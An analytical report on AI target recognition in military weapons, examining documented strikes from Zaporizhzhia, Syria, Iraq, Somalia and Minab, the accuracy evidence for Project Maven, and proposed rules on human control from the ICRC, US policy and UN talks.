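| Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | The area to attack | Selected targets in it |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | A petrol station | Selected an object there |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | The target | Detected a vehicle that people had missed |
| Iraq, February 2024 | The target | May have helped to find it |
| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | The target, apparently from old data | Unknown |

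### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Near the station, its software selected the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

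Investigators based this account on several findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza adds that none of the half-dozen flying together transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering them by radio, but drones flying to programmed coordinates would also transmit nothing. The onboard computer, an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin that sells for a few hundred dollars, provided stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images for navigation on it, along with code that revealed which types of object the drone would recognise and attack, which a drone that needed only coordinates would not use.

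Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, for information about the code and the link to that drone. Their account is detailed and fits the hardware, so it is probably right.

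Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The case is much weaker evidence of misidentification, because the immediate cause of the deaths was a steering failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Nothing published suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank.

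A successful flight would also have hit a petrol station in a city. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, but one that fuels an army can become a military objective. People chose the target before launch, so a perfect classifier would only have carried out their choice more precisely. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer reports that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear.

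Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Russian drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Simulation is a cheap way to produce training images, but a classifier trained on them can do much worse on real scenes, as Flynn and colleagues found with radar. Nobody has published the drone's error rate.

The city has responded with about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Tom's Hardware also reports that people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may protect the propane tanks, but a drone that doesn't find one might select another object that looks like one, or crash among people as the July drone did.

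Ukrainian investigators have linked Nvidia's Jetson Orin computing module to four families of Russian weapons, including the V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell the modules in Russia or design them for military use, and that it cannot track them after sale. The module can also run ordinary navigation software, so finding one in a weapon does not establish that the weapon selects its own targets.

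Kramer also reports the argument for such software that an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, whereas a weapon with a camera could in principle turn away from civilians. But the weapon needs instructions to do so, and the published findings on the Zaporizhzhia drone mention types of object to attack but nothing that would make it break off an attack.

### Ukraine's autonomous strikes

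The Russian and Ukrainian armies already used AI in drones, but mostly for the last part of the flight. A pilot picked the target, and the software kept the drone on course even if jamming cut the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik drone as working this way. The software only has to follow the chosen object, not identify it. But if it loses that object behind smoke or trees and locks on to a similar one nearby, the pilot's choice no longer protects the people there.

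Ukraine has gone further in tests. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off mission near Bakhmut two years earlier. Operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The operators had in effect declared everyone in the area a target, so the software did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. As with an engagement zone, civilians' safety depended on the operators being right about who was there.

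Telling civilian from military targets becomes harder as the fighting spreads. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, an interview with the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, describes a band more than 18 miles wide along the front where either army can kill anyone on foot or in a vehicle. A band that wide can include villages where people still live.

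Fedorov said that Ukraine had also tested a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its targets without any radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and according to Digital Trends he said the tests killed no civilians. The claim comes from the minister responsible and is hard to interpret without the number of flights. For example, a weapon that kills a civilian on 14% of its flights has about a 5% chance of killing none in 20 flights. Fuel stores are also an easier test, since a large fuel tank is easier to recognise than a truck and less likely to have moved since the operators last saw it.

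*Ukranian Drones*, an article on Ukraine's drone developers, reports that drones under full human control are still far more common than partly autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. Some developers, however, have automated several successive steps of a mission.

### What Project Maven does

Project Maven, the US military's best-known use of target recognition, leaves the attack to people. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to speed up its search for targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. One is a set of computer-vision algorithms, trained on large amounts of drone video and other images, that detect objects such as vehicles in new footage. The other is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen.

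Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and author of a book on the project, calls the result "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Dots on a map give details such as an object's coordinates, what it is, and whether it is friendly. An error can therefore come from the image classifier or any other source, and the person looking at the dot may not know which source supplied the label.

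Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over. In 2026 the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a permanent programme across the military, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

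Officials mainly praise Maven's speed. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars and The Independent, reports two claims by Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency that adopted the project. He said that Maven produced 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to select and which to dismiss, and that 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting team behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Producing more targets does not show that they are identified more accurately.

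The same investigation describes Lavender, an Israeli program that at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. Lavender identified people by their apparent links to Hamas rather than by matching a sensor reading to a type of object, so its record is weak evidence of how accurate automatic target recognition (ATR) is.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

The often-repeated figure of about 60% for Maven's accuracy comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. She reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

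Manson's book gives lower figures for the first generation of models. According to Bot Mutiny, their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Airwars reported in March 2026 that accuracy could also drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape suddenly. Airwars also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems, which is consistent with tests of classifiers on unfamiliar scenes.

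These figures are too old to show Maven's accuracy today. The 60% figure is nearly three years old, the book's figures are older, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Public accounts from 2026 still rely on these numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that improvement has reached Maven.

The figures also do not measure the risk to civilians, because they leave out how often Maven or a soldier mistakes a civilian truck for a tank.

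### Barisha and Iraq

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

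If this account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly. The mistake was to treat its passengers as a threat, and a perfectly accurate detector would have produced the same alert. The software may have contributed to the deaths by finding something that people had overlooked. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and has never released the results of a second review.

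The case in Iraq is less clear. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. The Defense Department later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

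A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, because a command that cannot tell which strikes used AI might have no indication of it even when it was used.

Even a confirmed link to Maven would not show that the software misidentified anything. Al-Rawi's brother said the missile hit a parked car a few metres from him. The car, military or not, could have been the intended target, with al-Rawi too close to it.

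### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven changed the overall risk to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with Airwars, compared two periods in Somalia to examine this question. Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Bot Mutiny gives Airwars's counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

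| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of that rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect the higher toll per strike. Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, since the project was meant to find more targets faster, but that would be a different problem from misidentifying targets.

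The change in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. About 9 of the earlier strikes (1 in 7) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the later ones (1 in 5). If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. This rough calculation treats strikes as independent and assumes that Airwars found harm equally well in both periods.

The larger difficulty is that other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed rules requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Strikes had begun to rise sharply by that spring, before Maven arrived. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have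 raised the number of strikes, the risk in each one, or both.

The new, looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven came into use, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. A fairer comparison would use only strikes under the looser rules and separate those that Maven supported from those it did not, but researchers cannot make it because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. They could instead look for a country where the rules loosened but Maven was absent. If Maven supported only a few of the 153 strikes, even a large effect on those would barely change the total.

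One strike in the "after" period shows why we can't determine the cause of deaths by counting them. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 attack in Somalia in which people mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. The strike belongs in the total whether or not Maven had any part in it, and people make this mistake without software too.

Shabibi acknowledges these limits and writes that it is nearly impossible to establish the role of AI from the available cases. He also finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somali data, but the data do not establish that Maven increased harm either, because looser rules could have masked an improvement in accuracy.

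Somalia might have suited the software better than other places, since developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described the country to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Developers get useful practice in a lenient testing ground, but they have less reason to count their mistakes there.

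Palantir did not address the figures directly. Its spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring war and to protecting civilians if war came. To support the claim about protecting civilians, the company or the Pentagon would have to publish how often people attack the wrong object with and without Maven.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes it as apparently an American strike that killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. About a month into the war, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

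Emerging evidence suggests that the strike relied on old target data. According to *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, an online essay by benvanroo in favour of military AI, the data predated the building's conversion from a military compound to a school. This closely resembles the example of the school in a former barracks. On this account, people had failed to update a record, and the strike did not require a sensor to misread anything.

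Crootof compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, including seven children, in 2021. Neither involved AI, so removing Maven would not eliminate this kind of mistake.

The essay argues that AI's precision will save lives. In a case like Minab, better software could compare recent images with old ones and flag a playground, new gates or children arriving each morning. This is technically plausible, and a change visible from above is easier to detect than a truck's hidden cargo. But it requires recent images of every site on the list, and planners have to remove a flagged site from the list until a person has checked it. Software that relies on the old record would pass its error on faster.

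*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, finds that much of the debate about autonomous weapons covers only half of the responsibility to protect civilians, which is to keep the weapons themselves from causing harm. AI could also help militaries detect civilians whom people have overlooked. The Minab evidence supports the need for such a tool but does not show whether one would work.

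Faster planning could leave less time for such checks. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar presented this as a productivity gain, and it could be one if planners used the time saved to check old records. If they use it to add targets, they give each record less attention than before.

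### Strikes without usable records

The number of US strikes that Maven has supported remains classified, so nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate from the known cases, even if every one of them proves to be a software mistake. Public records also omit the cases in which the software helped. Whitworth's 1,000 decisions an hour include targets that Maven dismissed, and if it correctly dismissed a family's car, there was no strike for a monitoring group to investigate.

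Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the civilian-harm assessments that the US military makes after strikes and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If planners copied that notice into the record of each strike, CENTCOM could at least say whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi.

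DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. The command still publishes the number of strikes it carries out in Somalia, but outsiders must rely on local reports and monitoring groups for the number of civilians killed.

The record on autonomous drones depends on what survives the explosion. Investigators could read the Russian software because some drones failed to detonate and nobody had encrypted their computers. A drone that destroys its own computer leaves much less to examine, and encryption would hide the list of targets even if the computer survived. Autonomous drones may therefore have killed civilians before the first documented deaths.

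## What human input supplies and which rules require it

Before the drone hit Zaporizhzhia, people had chosen the petrol station and the types of object the software would look for, although nobody steered the drone. Every weapon that recognises targets depends on such choices. Much of the argument over regulation is about which choices a person must make and how close to the attack they must make them.

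### Where people add what the sensor lacks

People can supply missing information at five points. The times in the table are rough.

| What a person does | Errors this can catch | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | Limits so broad that civilian objects meet them | Weeks or months before use |
| Chooses the place and period | Civilians or lookalikes in the area | Hours or days, with recent surveillance |
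| Keeps civilian traffic data current | A known flight, ship or convoy that meets the criteria | Minutes, repeated while the weapon is on |
| Approves each attack | A wrong label, or civilian use of a correctly labelled object | Seconds to hours, depending on the evidence |
| Stops an attack | Mistakes that someone notices after the order to fire | Seconds, and a working link |

A fault in the criteria affects every weapon that uses them, so correcting it early helps most. Engineers could have narrowed Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles to the weapons they knew Iraq had, long before the Tornado took off. But the people who write criteria cannot know which truck will be carrying shells on a given day.

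People choose the place and period using their knowledge of the battlefield. For loitering munitions that can attack on their own, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that people set the area, loitering time and target category in advance. On land, this knowledge goes out of date quickly. If operators confirm that an area is empty and the weapon arrives 30 minutes later, a car travelling at 60 km/h could have driven in from 30 km away.

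For aircraft, current traffic data fills part of that gap. Iran Air Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so a printed timetable was a poor guide, but a direct line to civil air traffic controllers might have let the crew of the *Vincennes* identify it before they fired. Cars and pedestrians have no such controllers, and although aid convoys can share their routes, the information has to reach the person about to fire.

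Approval is the only one of the five in which a person judges a particular object just before the attack. That person can notice that a bulldozer has been labelled as a tank or, if they have evidence about the cargo, that a correctly labelled truck is carrying grain.

Whether anyone can stop an attack once it has started depends on the weapon. A missile that flies 20 km at 800 m/s gives a crew 25 seconds to notice a mistake and abort, if the missile accepts an abort command. A gun round that flies 1.5 km at 1,000 m/s gives them 1.5 seconds, and they cannot recall it. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off at any point after launch.

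In the 2017 SIPRI survey, 50 of the 154 systems only advised operators and 49 could attack by themselves. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the software's limits often mattered little, because many systems only gave advice or operated where civilians were unlikely to be present. The count is now out of date, since it predates the drones that Russia and Ukraine have built since 2022, many of which fly over towns.

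### Approval in seconds

Critics of human-in-the-loop weapons argue that a person who has a few seconds to accept a machine's label approves the attack in name only. Sometimes the threat's speed and range limit the time available. If a ship detects a missile 25 km away flying toward it at 280 m/s, the missile will arrive in 89 seconds, and a crew that must fire before it comes within 5 km has 71 seconds.

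For planned strikes, the time available to review each target depends partly on staffing. The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, a Russian-language article, cites a Washington Post report that the US military used the AI company Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a team with ten people on duty at all times would have had more than 14 minutes.

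More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The captain of the *Vincennes* had more than three minutes, and his ship had correct altitude data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have gained little from extra minutes with the same screen, because the software had already used the missing IFF reply.

Human approval is useful when the approver has evidence that the software did not use and is free to refuse. A few seconds can then be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a filed flight plan matches the contact. Without such evidence, the objection is right, and experiments on automation bias roughly indicate how often people accept a wrong label.

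An armed force could measure this by including known civilian contacts in exercises and counting how many its crews refuse to attack. If a crew approved attacks on all 30 civilian contacts, its true refusal rate would probably be below 10%, because a crew that refused one in ten would approve all 30 only about 4% of the time. The test would also need real threats, because otherwise a crew that refused every attack would get a perfect score.

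When a weapon has to fire within a few seconds, people must provide useful input beforehand, by setting tight criteria, closing airspace and supplying current flight data. Requiring approval to fire would be mostly a formality, since an operator would have little time to assess the target.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The restrictions the ICRC has suggested since 2021 include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature and limiting use to places without civilians or civilian objects. It also wants limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon can operate, and a person who can supervise the weapon and switch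 it off.

These limits address the software's weaknesses. The limit on targets confines the software to the nature test, which suits it best, so an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not a ferry hired to carry troops. The limit on place reduces the harm from recognition mistakes, since software that mistakes tractors for tanks does not endanger farmers in an area with no tractors. The Zaporizhzhia attack would have broken both limits, because a petrol station is not military by nature and this one was in a city.

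Air defence is the hardest case for the proposal. The proposal's limit on location, read literally, would forbid automatic interception of rockets over a town, where interception saves the most civilians. An exception for weapons that fire only at incoming munitions would answer most of this objection, because rockets carry no people and few civilian objects resemble them. The exception would still have to depend on how narrow the criteria are and what else is flying, because Patriot was also defending itself against missiles when it hit the Tornado.

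The proposal would also rule out autonomous attack in much of a land war, because armies can rarely be sure that villages near the front are empty. The ICRC presumably intends this. But it would be a real military disadvantage for an army whose drones lose their radio links to jamming, and Ukraine has more reason than most countries to refuse the proposal.

### Target profiles

Campaigners often base their proposals on the *target profile*, the set of sensor readings that will make a weapon attack. The British organisation Article 36, a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, developed the idea. Checklist rules and target library entries are both target profiles. Because a weapon reacts to sensor readings, its profile covers everything that produces them, including objects the designers didn't have in mind, such as a tractor.

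Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Under these rules, no profile could represent a person, and users would have to understand the remaining profiles well enough to foresee what will match them. One reason for the ban on targeting people is that readings of a human body show very little about the person's status, which was the problem with robotic sentry guns. The UN human rights office adds that weapons of this kind could spread to armed groups and criminals.

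A ban on profiles of people would not solve most of the problem of civilian objects. A weapon that targets cars would comply with the ban, even though it also kills whoever is inside. Campaigners therefore rely on the second requirement, that users understand the profile, to protect people in vehicles and buildings.

That requirement doesn't ensure that a weapon spares civilian objects. Anyone can understand the profile of a pressure-activated anti-vehicle mine, which is a single weight threshold, but a loaded tractor still sets it off. A learned classifier might spare the tractor even if nobody can understand how it works. Campaigners can fairly reply that a commander who knows what triggers the mine can keep it off farmland, but wouldn't know where an opaque classifier is safe to use. Tests of radar classifiers support this reply, since accuracy fell sharply when the background or viewing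 angle changed. A workable rule would probably have to require measured error rates in the expected conditions as well as an understandable profile.

### Directive 3000.09 and appropriate judgement

US policy sets no fixed point at which a person must act. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the guidelines were meant to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. The directive lists causes of such failures, including human error, software faults, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks.

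A 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. The outlet also quoted Michael Horowitz, who then headed the responsible Pentagon office and has co-written experiments on automation bias, as telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

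A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's gun, a moored torpedo and a drone that can watch a building for hours leave room for human judgement at different points. A single rule that suited one of them would suit the others poorly. Under a standard of "appropriate" judgement, a navy can rely on tight criteria and engagement zones for the gun and require human approval for the drone.

But a word like "appropriate" gets its meaning from decisions in particular cases, as "reasonable" does in the courts. The public cannot see these decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how the review applied to any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore don't know of any design that officials have rejected for leaving too little to human judgment.

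Other governments use phrases that are no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgement and care. Forty-two states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

A bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would make the American phrase more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

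The last two provisions would improve the evidence most. Investigators have rarely been able to establish what software contributed to a strike, and a log of near misses would begin to show how often crews catch an error in time. For a learned classifier, however, a record of "logic" might be just a list of scores, so a useful record would also include the image, the software version and what the operator saw.

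### The case for better recognition

Supporters of military AI argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Work's comparison with human error in Afghanistan is one basis for this view. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. If software mistakes fewer civilian trucks for military ones than soldiers do, a rule that leaves the decision to soldiers upholds a principle but puts the people in those trucks at greater risk.

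That reasoning is sound if the premise is true. No armed force has published error rates for people and software judging the same contacts in the same conditions, so the premise remains unproven for the weapons now in use. The argument also covers only mistakes about the type of object, and does not address what a correctly recognised truck is carrying.

More accurate software can leave civilians worse off if armed forces use it to attack more often. Suppose 4% of attacks hit the wrong object, and better software halves this to 2%. If the number of attacks then rises from 100 to 300, the number of mistakes rises from four to six. The extra attacks may still have been worth making for military reasons.

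Most proposed rules would still allow much of the benefit of better recognition. An armed force can let recognition software pause an attack but not start one, so that the software can flag a vehicle that looks like an ambulance or a site on an old list that now has a playground. A false alarm causes a delay or a missed target. Neither the ICRC's proposal nor the campaigners' would forbid this use. The proposals conflict with the case for better recognition mainly when a weapon has no link to a person or no time to wait for a person's decision. In those cases, it seems fair to ask the weapon's supporters for test results from similar terrain and traffic before they deploy it.

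### What a weapons review can examine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

With a written checklist, a reviewer can read every limit and ask which civilian objects fall within it. Engineers can test the software on recorded airline flights and on values just inside and outside each limit, and the same input should always give the same answer. If someone later changes a speed limit from 250 to 200 metres per second, comparing the two versions shows the change, and the reviewer can repeat only the tests it affects.

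The review still cannot establish that the weapon is safe everywhere. A checklist that matches no airliner over the open ocean may match dozens near an airport. The reviewer therefore needs to attach conditions to the approval, such as minimum distances from air routes, and commanders have to follow them.

A reviewer of a learned classifier has no explicit limits to read, but can examine the training images and check who labelled them and which civilian classes they include. Test results can show how often the classifier labels each civilian class as military, how it handles unfamiliar objects, and how much its accuracy falls in snow or from a new angle.

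Such tests need many images. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent images of civilian vehicles, the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that it mislabels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 images without an error. Near-identical pictures of the same van do not count as independent, and the result applies only to the kinds of vehicle and conditions in the sample.

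Retraining changes a classifier's weights, and therefore which objects it mislabels. Suppose the old version mislabels 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, scattered across many types. The new version also mislabels 20, but they are all 20 of the ambulances in the test set. The overall error rate is still 2%, though the weapon has become much more dangerous to the wounded. Reviewers would need to compare results class by class after every update. They would also need new images each time, because developers who keep testing on the same set gradually fit the classifier to it. Weekly updates with 3,000 new images each would require 156,000 images a year.

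A state could fix the weights after the review and treat each later version as a new weapon, which is safe but slow. It could also approve an update procedure in advance, with set tests and a maximum error rate for each civilian class. It would then require a full review only when an update fails a test or the weapon is moved to different terrain. The second approach seems more practical in a long war, if someone outside the development team runs the tests.

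Recent American policy on weapons that shoot down drones aims to speed up this process. A memorandum signed on 28 September 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must treat delay as a risk, which is reasonable when enemy drones are attacking a base. Ten days may be enough to read a checklist or a file of classifier tests, but it is hardly enough to collect new images if the file has gaps.

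According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum also bars the services from repeating a weapon's safety review if its configuration and intended use have not changed, unless a "material change" has introduced a new risk. How often anyone rechecks a learned classifier could depend on whether retraining counts as a new configuration or a material change.

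Monitoring after deployment could catch faults that a review misses, but it isn't guaranteed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and a sample of 10 out of more than 300 is too small to estimate a rate for the whole Pentagon.

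### American policy under revision

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and does not appear to have announced one since. The 2023 text remains the best public guide until the update is released.

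Other documents suggest that the human role is shifting from approving attacks to supervising them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. The doctrine also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes present practice and doesn't contradict a plan to change it.

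The Pentagon has also pressed suppliers to drop their own limits. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. AP reported that Hegseth insisted the Pentagon be able to use the technology in any way it considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. If suppliers can't set such limits, more depends on how the directive defines appropriate judgement.

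Congress may settle some of this, but Liang described the Senate bill's passage as uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely draws on, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

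An expert group met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish a text that could serve as the basis for an agreement. On the last day, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours pressing for changes, The Insider reports, citing The Washington Post. The group removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before an attack, as well as wording that such weapons should work predictably and reliably. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government commented.

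A navy could object in good faith to a rule that someone must check every target, because a close-in weapon may have to fire before anyone can check. Drafters could have met that objection with an exception for incoming missiles. The removal of "reliably" is harder to defend on practical grounds, because NSPM-11 tells American agencies to ensure that their own AI is reliable and controllable. A government may be willing to set itself a standard but not want other states to judge whether it has met it.

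The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

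The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had backed treaty negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Those states could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the landmine ban.
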